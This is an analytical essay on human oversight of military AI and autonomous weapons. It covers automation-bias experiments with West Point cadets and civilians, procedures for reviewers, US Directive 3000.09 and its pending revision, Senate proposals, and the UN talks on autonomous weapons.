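A single operator may also supervise a group of drones that share information and divide up the work. If each drone asks for a decision once every five minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, twenty drones would produce four requests a minute, or two minutes of work every minute. Ten would keep the operator busy without a pause. Five would leave the operator half of each minute to watch for problems that the drones hadn't reported.

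An army could have each person supervise more drones by making the drones send requests less often, but the supervisor would know less about what each one was doing. Requests will also arrive in bunches, because the same jammer or enemy column affects several drones at once. The average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many drones one person can handle in a fight.

The limits should specify what happens when the supervisor doesn't answer. The drones can fly home or move to a safer position without a reply, but they should wait for one before attacking. The group also needs a shared limit on attacks. If all 20 drones use the same classifier, they may all mistake the same kind of farm vehicle for a launcher. A rule that stops the group after two attacks until a person has seen the results would limit the damage, though it would also slow the group when the classifier was right.

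### From prediction straight to action

White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that speed is changing the observe-orient-decide-act cycle. First, software merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensors into one picture for the pilot. Next, it anticipates what the enemy might do. Finally, it predicts a single outcome with a confidence score and acts once the score passes a set threshold. The person sets in advance the conditions under which the machine will act, and no longer decides whether to act. White's examples already in use are Aegis, the Phalanx close-in gun, Israel's Iron Dome and self-guiding drones in Ukraine.

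White is right that commanders are making more of their decisions earlier. But the examples don't support the strongest version of the argument, that a force wins by predicting an enemy's move and acting first. Air defences predict where an object already in flight will be a few seconds later, which depends largely on its speed and course. Predicting that an enemy will attack tomorrow means guessing its intentions, for which the evidence is much weaker. Aegis is also an imperfect example, because the US Navy normally requires a person's approval before it fires.

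A system that acts on predictions can still use feedback. The Dutch journal Militaire Spectator describes a rival cycle called predict, act, indicate and model. People act on a prediction, keep looking for signs that it was wrong, and adjust the model behind it. An automated defence could similarly pause when an interceptor finds no missile where the system expected one.

Success can make people stop looking for such signs. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that faster systems make orientation, the step in which people interpret what they see, more important but also more vulnerable, and most vulnerable after a run of successes. Patriot's record against real missiles might have strengthened a crew's trust in the system, but that record gave little evidence of how the system would label a friendly fighter.

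White also warns that a sensor glitch or a deliberate deception could set off a chain reaction between two nuclear-armed states with automated responses, leading to a "flash war". White compares this to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs cut the value of US shares by roughly a trillion dollars within minutes. The comparison fits forces that react automatically to each other's movements, but it fits an interceptor aimed at an incoming missile less well, because the interceptor usually does little damage to the other side unless it hits the wrong object.

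Several of White's remedies are limits set in advance. Commanders would require near-certainty before automatic action in an ambiguous crisis and accept less when survival depends on speed. When a system's confidence was low, it would default to a defensive or passive response. Specialist teams would try to fool their own side's systems, and random checks would require staffs to reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan. However, a confidence threshold helps only if the scores are reliable. If a system labels a friendly fighter as a missile with a score of 0.99, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 won't protect the pilot.

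### Which engagements need this speed

Automatic fire is easiest to justify when an attack is already under way, a person would have too little time to assess it, and the defenders have no practical way to gain more time. A mass missile attack on a ship meets all three conditions, as do many ballistic missile attacks. Sanders (2009) argued that responses to these ballistic missile attacks must be nearly automatic to be effective.

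INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* takes the stricter view that designating and engaging targets should require immediate human evaluation and approval. This requirement is hard to accept for defence at sea, because it would leave the officer in the first example one second per missile. It is much more persuasive for attacks, because the attacking force can usually wait.

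A fictional case in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, shows how an attack can seem as urgent as defending against an incoming missile. At 02:47 an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal adviser has 30 seconds. The officer has never met the people who spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. If the 90 seconds run out, the force may lose its chance to strike, but the delay doesn't expose the headquarters to a missile. Unless the target is about to kill someone, the officer can refuse and the staff can look for the target again.

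Vincennes falls between these cases. An F-14 attack would have left little time to respond, but nobody had confirmed that one was under way. The time available also depended on where the ship was. Crowe noted that operating close to an airfield can severely erode the advantage of a long-range radar, though he still supported sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf because of Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles.

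Commanders defending something they can't move can sometimes gain time by moving their sensors. At the bridge, detecting the 20 drones 6 kilometres further out would give the crew 280 seconds instead of 80. A person would then have 14 seconds to look at each drone instead of four.

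## How people judge when a machine advises them

Extra time helps a gun crew, an officer approving strikes or a colonel choosing between ranked plans only if someone uses it to check the machine's answer. Several experiments have measured how people respond to advice from software, though most participants were civilians and none of their choices had real consequences.

### Relying on a machine too much or too little

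Automation bias, or relying on a machine too much, produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, such as approving a strike on a grain lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the software gave no alert, such as overlooking a launcher in plain view on the drone video. Omissions are harder to investigate because there may be no recorded decision. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same.

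Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than human judgment. An officer who once saw the classifier mistake a tractor for a tank might ignore its next ten labels, although nine are right. Kahn and colleagues give USS Vincennes as an example and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official investigation doesn't support that description, because the Navy relied on the crew to identify aircraft types.

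Nobody can tell from a single decision whether an officer relied on the machine too much. Suppose a vehicle can have one of two labels, the officer picks the right one 77 per cent of the time, the software does so 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the software is right 73 per cent of the time, so she should usually change her mind. If the software were right only 60 per cent of the time overall, it would be right in just 31 per cent of their disagreements, and she should usually keep her own answer. The consequences of each mistake matter too. A mediocre classifier's label might be reason enough to hold fire but not to open fire.

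### The rare errors of an accurate system

People can get worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The review appeared in a medical informatics journal, and its findings may not carry over fully to war, where an enemy may build decoys to fool the software.

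Boredom probably explains some of the effect, but a careful reviewer would also learn from experience to object less. In this invented example, an officer reviews 1,000 recommendations from each of two systems and judges 90 per cent of each set correctly.

| | Software right 80% of the time | Software right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations she catches | 180 | 9 |
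| Right recommendations she rejects | 80 | 99 |
| Share of her objections that are right | 69% | 8% |

With the better software, 11 of every 12 objections are mistaken. She may stop raising them, and then all ten wrong recommendations would get through. But if her objections were always upheld, there would be 100 errors instead of ten, because she would miss one wrong recommendation and reject 99 good ones. An objection should therefore lead to another check, and nobody should fire until it is finished unless waiting would be more dangerous. The more accurate software is still well worth having, because even if she caught none of its errors, there would be only ten, compared with 100 if she had the final say over the weaker system.

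People who review plans face the same difficulty. The best tool in the Nellis sprints was reported to produce viable plans 97 per cent of the time, so at that rate a staff would see one unviable plan in about 33.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

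Participants had to decide from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden.

In about eight out of nine rounds, participants received advice after their first answer and could then change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice and their first answer was final. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right.

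| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The breakdown by type of adviser uses lower overall switching rates, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, and the paper doesn't explain why these differ from the 14 and 23 per cent. Civilians switch about 1.6 times as often as cadets in the higher figures and 1.8 times as often in the lower ones, so the lower figures are still useful for comparing conditions.

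On the lower scale, cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when its testing was described as unfinished. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent) made little difference. The description of testing hardly affected civilians, who changed 11.7 per cent of their answers for tested advisers and 11.4 per cent for the others. They changed slightly more for an AI (12.1 per cent) than for a human (11.1 per cent), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

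Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets respond to evidence of reliability, as the Army wants. The cadets behaved sensibly given what they knew, but the advice was right about half the time under either description, so the label they responded to was no guide to its reliability. Officers could respond in the same way to claims in a supplier's brochure. The finding is a good reason to show officers test results from conditions like their own and to tell them who ran the tests.

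### How far the comparison goes

Changing one's mind is an error only when the advice is wrong, so the overall switching rates can't show which group judged better. The civilians got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one with extensive training.

The results for wrong advice are more informative. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent in the table appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, but the gap between the groups is large enough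 to take seriously.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much weaker. The researchers counted it as aversion when a participant did not switch to correct advice, and they concluded that cadets were just as averse as civilians. But they also seem to have counted rounds in which the participant already agreed with the advice, and keeping a correct answer after the software confirms it isn't aversion. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so civilians should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice and cadets about 524. The researchers' totals are 1,592 and 516, close to what we would expect if they had not removed the rounds of agreement.

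Cadets probably began with more correct answers, so they had fewer wrong ones to change. The similar percentages could therefore hide a difference in how willingly the two groups accepted good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. They could settle much of this by publishing the results for only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

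It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. The researchers think military education and training with AI may be responsible, though they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation little support, because participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group each person was in. The analysis also can't separate the effect of a West Point education from other differences, since the cadets had passed strict admissions, most had grown up in America, and they may have put more effort into a survey that their course director had sent them.

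The civilians had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a language model. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft from its wings is no easier in 2025 than in 2022. That is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI may have changed a great deal in those three years. A stronger test would randomly assign cadets from the same year to take the AI training before or after the experiment. It would also measure errors of omission, which this experiment couldn't because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

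### The nine-country baseline

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom did the same task. Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred an AI to a human.

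Willingness to follow an AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent in between, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

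If the curve reflects cause and effect, a short introductory course could leave soldiers more easily swayed by software than no course at all. The survey can't establish that, because it compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned. It also had few participants at the upper end. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86.

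A smaller finding is better evidence of how well people judge. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared changes of answer that corrected a mistake with those that introduced one. About half the changes were corrections among participants with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with more. So knowing about AI may help people choose when to follow it, which is more useful than following it less often.

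Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft right changed 18 per cent of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed more than 25 per cent. The skilled group also distinguished more between tested and untested AI, switching about 20 per cent of the time when the AI had been tested and 16 per cent when it had not.

Information about whether the algorithm had completed its testing mainly influenced participants who already trusted AI, while those with below-average trust paid little attention to it. A reliability report may therefore do little to persuade sceptical officers to use a good tool. Letting them try the tool on problems with known answers might work better.

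### What senior officers say they trust

Experienced officers may judge differently from cadets. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of an imaginary AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision, level of autonomy and oversight, and how many civilians it killed, which made it possible to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

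On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manual operation less than shared control. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under American or international regulation than under none. Whether China or Russia used the same technology made no clear difference to their trust.

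One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that is algorithm aversion, but it could also mean only that the officer would always want to check the AI's recommendations. Lushenko measured what officers said they would trust and did not test whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. The ratings may also mix trust with approval. An officer may give a low score to a system that kills many civilians because they object to its design, even if they believe it works as designed.

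The West Point results are a reason not to predict behaviour from such attitudes. As a group, the cadets were more doubtful than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people, and they also followed wrong advice less often. But individual participants' attitudes did not predict who would follow wrong advice. An army choosing reviewers for a targeting cell should therefore test how they handle good and bad recommendations, since asking whether they trust AI may reveal very little.

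### Whether leaders lose judgement or never acquire it

A reviewer can resist wrong advice only if they have their own idea of the right answer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI will gradually take this ability away from commanders. They build on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Officers develop it through study, experience and repeatedly making their own decisions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that if officers instead spend years approving AI recommendations, experienced commanders will lose the ability and junior ones will never develop it.

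Drinkall expects language models to cause more trouble than older tools, because their fluent justifications may persuade an officer who would have questioned a score given without an explanation. He argues that an officer needs enough time and enough knowledge of the system's limits to compare its options critically.

These arguments concern what should happen over a career, but the experiments lasted only minutes. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, so their results don't show how ten years of working with a planning assistant would affect them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when they were demonstrably wrong. The estimates for cadets and civilians were far lower, at 8 and 18 per cent respectively, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count as acceptance.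 Even the higher figure would measure deference at one moment rather than loss of skill.

Evidence from other fields needs similar care. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences. Such cases can show that knowledgeable people make serious mistakes with automation. But because researchers pick cases where something went wrong, the cases can't show how often such mistakes happen or whether the people involved were once more skilled. Pilots also tend to find out about an error sooner than targeting staff do.

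To measure loss of skill, an army could test experienced planners without the software before they adopt it and again a year later, and compare them with a similar group that keeps working by hand. The claim that young officers never acquire judgement needs a different test, because they have no earlier skill to compare. The army would have to follow two groups of new lieutenants, one trained with the software from the start and one that learned by hand first, and test each group with and without it. The tests should include problems in which the obvious plan defeats the commander's purpose, because a test of arithmetic would mostly measure how much arithmetic each group had practised.

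Software could also give junior officers more practice, so its effect on their judgement is uncertain. A lieutenant who now plans two river crossings a year on exercise could plan fifty against a simulated enemy and see the result of each. Whether that builds judgement depends on who makes the choices. To practise deciding rather than approving, the lieutenant would have to commit to a plan before the software offers one.

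Some skills are not worth preserving. An army can let its officers forget how to calculate fuel needs by hand, as long as they can still tell when a timetable is impossible.

### Procedures for reviewers

The simplest precaution is to have reviewers record their own estimate before they see the machine's. An intelligence officer would label the truck from the drone video and then see the classifier's label. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, so the researchers could see who changed an answer and in which direction. Neither compared this order with showing the advice first, so they don't show that recording an estimate reduces errors. Recording one could even encourage algorithm aversion, if people defend an answer because they have written it down. The procedure also takes time, so a headquarters might require it for every strike near civilians and for a random sample of routine decisions.

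Independent confirmation has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which reports that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. If software labels a truck as a launcher, an operator therefore still needs to check the truck, even when the software explains why it applied that label.

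The second source has to be able to produce a different answer from the first. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1 per cent. That gain disappears if both rely on the same outdated database.

The aircraft experiments can't establish how long a minimum review time should be, though it seems obvious that one would help. The harder rounds combined less time with more hidden features and always came last. People switched slightly more in those rounds, by three or four percentage points in the nine-country study, but the cause could have been haste, poor images or fatigue. An army could test review times by giving reviewers the same set of nominations with 30 seconds, two minutes or five minutes for each. It should record both how many wrong nominations they approve and how many right ones they reject, since reviewers given more time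 may just become more reluctant to approve anything.

The finding that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate supports Lipsky's proposal to train with faulty models. Instructors could plant wrong labels among the right ones and tell trainees afterwards which were wrong. But trainees who know that half the advice is bad will learn to reject it, and that habit would be harmful with a system that is usually right. Instructors should therefore vary the proportion of errors between exercises and include some correct advice that looks surprising. They should mark trainees down for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice.

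Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to keep a way of working without AI, which requires regular practice. The aircraft studies offer some indirect support, since people in the nine-country study who were better at identifying aircraft unaided relied less on the AI. But in the West Point analysis, practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The software will sometimes be unavailable, which is a stronger reason to practise and doesn't depend on either result. Units should time these exercises and have experienced officers grade the plans to learn how much slower and worse their planning is without the tool.

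Procedures alone can also cause overreliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator. Training individual reviewers won't correct such orders. Patriot crews in 2003 worked under a largely automatic procedure, and the dispute over Lavender is partly about how much uncertainty commanders accepted.

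A log would help reveal such problems if it covered acceptances as well as overrides. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The reports are more useful than the boards for measuring judgement, because failures alone can't show how often reviewers were right.

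Suppose two officers each review 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and each overrides ten. The first rejects nine of the wrong ones and one good one. The second rejects one wrong one and nine good ones. The first lets one error through and the second lets through nine, but their override rates are identical, so a commander who sees only that rate can't tell them apart. Setting a target for the rate may make both officers' judgment worse.

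Checking the logged decisions requires correct answers, which are hardest to get for rejected targets because no strike follows and nobody inspects the result. Each week, the staff could pick a random sample of rejected and accepted nominations and have analysts who haven't seen the software's label check them against later imagery. Some cases would stay unresolved, and the analysts should record them that way. If they counted every unresolved rejection as a mistake, reviewers would soon learn that approving is safer for their careers.

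## The human judgement that policy requires, and who answers for the result

Experiments can show how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but governments have to decide how much checking to require before anyone fires. Most have answered with a short phrase about human judgement, oversight or control. The people who apply it still have to work out whether six minutes per target is enough, and who is accountable for a strike that kills the wrong people.

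### Four phrases

The US phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023. The Cove compares it with the wording of America's allies. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a British defence ministry document of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles for responsible military AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". In September 2025, 42 states urged "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to UN experts. Britain's wider policy on military AI also uses that phrase, but proposes to achieve it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves the amount of involvement as open as "appropriate" does.

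Judgement, oversight and control differ. At the river, the colonel exercises judgement over the anti-drone gun when he sets where and when it may operate. The operator exercises oversight by watching it fire, but he has control only if his command to stop can reach the gun before it hits something it shouldn't.

In the table below, the US entries come from the directive's detailed requirements. The other entries only spell out what each phrase implies, so they don't show how many rules accompany it.

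| Standard | Before an attack | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: appropriate human judgement | Test the weapon, train its operators, review its legality; senior officials approve some weapons | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or it stops or asks its operator | Collect data, watch for new risks and retest after changes |
| UK: appropriate human oversight | Decide how much oversight suits the situation | Somebody supervises the system | No duty in the phrase itself |
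| NATO: judgement, care and clear responsibility | Prepare the system with care and name who is responsible | Operate it with judgement and care | The responsible person answers for the result |
| Many states: meaningful human control | Rule out weapons that people can't control | A person has real influence over what the weapon attacks | No duty in the phrase itself |

The Cove treats the American, British and NATO wordings as closely related because the same law of war underlies them all. They differ over procedure, training and records, and these differences matter in practice when an officer uses an ally's software. Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no standard for a particular strike, and The Cove reports that Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard their partner has built into the tool.

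### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself once someone activates it. Autonomous weapons that an operator can override form a subcategory, which the directive calls operator-supervised.

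An attack drone that loses its link but keeps following the truck its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, and becomes autonomous only if it searches for another target. A missile that finds its target only after launch is also semi-autonomous, as long as crews use it in a way that makes the chosen target probably the only one its sensor can detect.

Groups of targets are harder to classify. "A particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific group, but every tank of a certain model does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation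 would answer for an unlawful strike on something else.

The problem grows quickly with time. A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be almost 7 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the swarm would have to search about 140 square kilometres, which might well contain other vehicles. A revised directive could require the operator to select the group again after a set time, or once its members have spread beyond a set distance.

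Some weapons can also move between categories without a hardware change. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. A change to settings or standing orders could remove that step. The directive makes the heads of the combatant commands responsible for preventing such a change unless the required officials have approved it.

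### What senior officials approve

The directive requires weapon designs that "allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement, which they may do before they switch the weapon on. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe how US forces have behaved, but the directive contains no such rule. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can engage targets without a person approving each engagement.

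The main safeguard for autonomous weapons is a senior review. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check that users can exercise judgement, that the weapon stays within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. For fielding, they also require completed legal reviews, realistic tests, trained operators and a monitoring plan. A substantial change to the algorithm, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

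Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and co-wrote the aircraft-identification studies, told Breaking Defense that a new working group would support the reviewers without replacing them. Its members are officials and officers from across the department. The arrangement spreads the technical work among people who understand it and leaves the decision with a few named officials.

Many weapons are exempt from the review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, jammers and other non-lethal systems used against equipment, and supervised weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles. Supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or occupied installations against sudden or mass attack are also exempt, as long as they fire only at equipment. The gun at the bridge would probably be exempt if officials count a defended crossing as an installation. Exempt weapons still need testing, training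 and a legal review.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for an "urgent military need". That is reasonable when troops are dying for lack of a defence. But during a long war most requests can be called urgent, so the number of waivers would be a good measure of how much the review still constrains anyone.

The directive aims to reduce the chance of weapons hitting unintended targets. Its standard is an "acceptable" level of risk, explicitly not the lowest possible one, which a force could reach by never firing. Reviewers must decide what is acceptable for each weapon. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, welcomed the 2023 edition for clarifying which weapons need closer scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) called that edition an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

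### Software that falls outside

The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that isn't a weapon system. Planning assistants and much of the software used to nominate targets therefore seem to fall outside it, since a person receives the output and orders the strike with a separate weapon.

A classifier inside an attack drone must pass the directive's tests, because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that identify targets and point them out to an operator. The same classifier on a headquarters computer may not have to, even though it could influence hundreds of strikes by many kinds of weapon. Whether it must depends on how broadly officials interpret "weapon system", which is defined in the department's dictionary rather than in the directive.

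Headquarters software still has to comply with the law of war, which applies to every strike, and with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, though KJZZ reported that auditors found officials didn't always follow those tenets. But nobody has to bring a new targeting assistant to the three senior officials before a headquarters starts using it. Just Security adds that the directive has no clear category for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and that in future the autonomy may lie in a network of connected platforms more than in any one weapon.

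Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Scholars are debating whether software that recommends targets needs another review whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. The Cove recommends that Australia define what would trigger a new review. A full legal review of every monthly update would be hard to staff. It would take less work to run each version on the same set of test cases and have lawyers review it only if its errors increased or changed in kind.

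### The revision due in September 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required a review every year after that. Under the memorandum, the new version is to ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the memorandum is meant to preserve clear lines of accountability.

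The memorandum makes commanders at every level answerable for obligations about unlawful surveillance, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans. Those obligations do not establish who is answerable when software recommends a strike on the wrong building in another country.

Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He worried that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident so that an ally would close its bases to US forces. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems. The Pentagon could close the largest gap in the 2023 edition by addressing that question.

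No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent doesn't mention one in her 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare. The January 2023 edition is therefore the latest public text, though the Pentagon could have changed its rules without announcing it.

In April this year, the Pentagon revised the joint doctrine on targeting without public disclosure, and Bloomberg later obtained the changes, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter adds that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

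Such chapters can cover capabilities that forces don't yet have, so this one doesn't permit anyone to stop approving strikes today. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". No one can check that claim until officials define "critical".

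### The Senate's attempt at a definition

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence authorisation bill on 10 June that would write more of this into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The committee kept the phrase, added "ultimate human responsibility", and listed what systems must provide:

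- supervision by a human operator, with a way to intervene or end the action
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- compliance with the law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a store of data on failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would have to assess how using AI affects soldiers' essential skills, which could produce some of the evidence missing from the debate over whether officers lose their judgement.

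Near misses may be the most valuable part of this data. If a reviewer stops a strike on a clinic, nobody dies and nobody investigates, but the same software error could kill people on the next shift. The repository would need staff to study what it collects, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that the systems work as expected.

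The committee's list is more precise than the directive, but it doesn't specify how much judgement a person must exercise. An officer with a stop button, a log and a screen full of data might still have only ten seconds to assess each target. NOTUS noted that the bill doesn't detail what human judgement would look like.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more discretion. In June the Senate bill had not reached the floor, and Liang thought it uncertain whether its provisions would become law. The two chambers must first agree on one text. The outcome matters because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a new directive, since he expects the military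 to want reliable weapons, but he said legislation on the human role in using force could make a difference.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That form could be a binding protocol, but the parties didn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, described this outcome as minimal.

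Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, so the talks failed by that measure.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the plan. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. The larger number may partly reflect the looser wording, because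 a state can support an "instrument" without wanting it to be binding.

The ICRC's proposal partly defines "meaningful human control". It would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict the rest. Under these rules, the gun at the bridge could still fire at drones, but a gun that selected soldiers as targets would be unlawful. Compliance is easier to verify in theory than "appropriate" judgement, but inspectors might find it hard to prove that a weapon that recognises vehicles hasn't also learned to recognise people.

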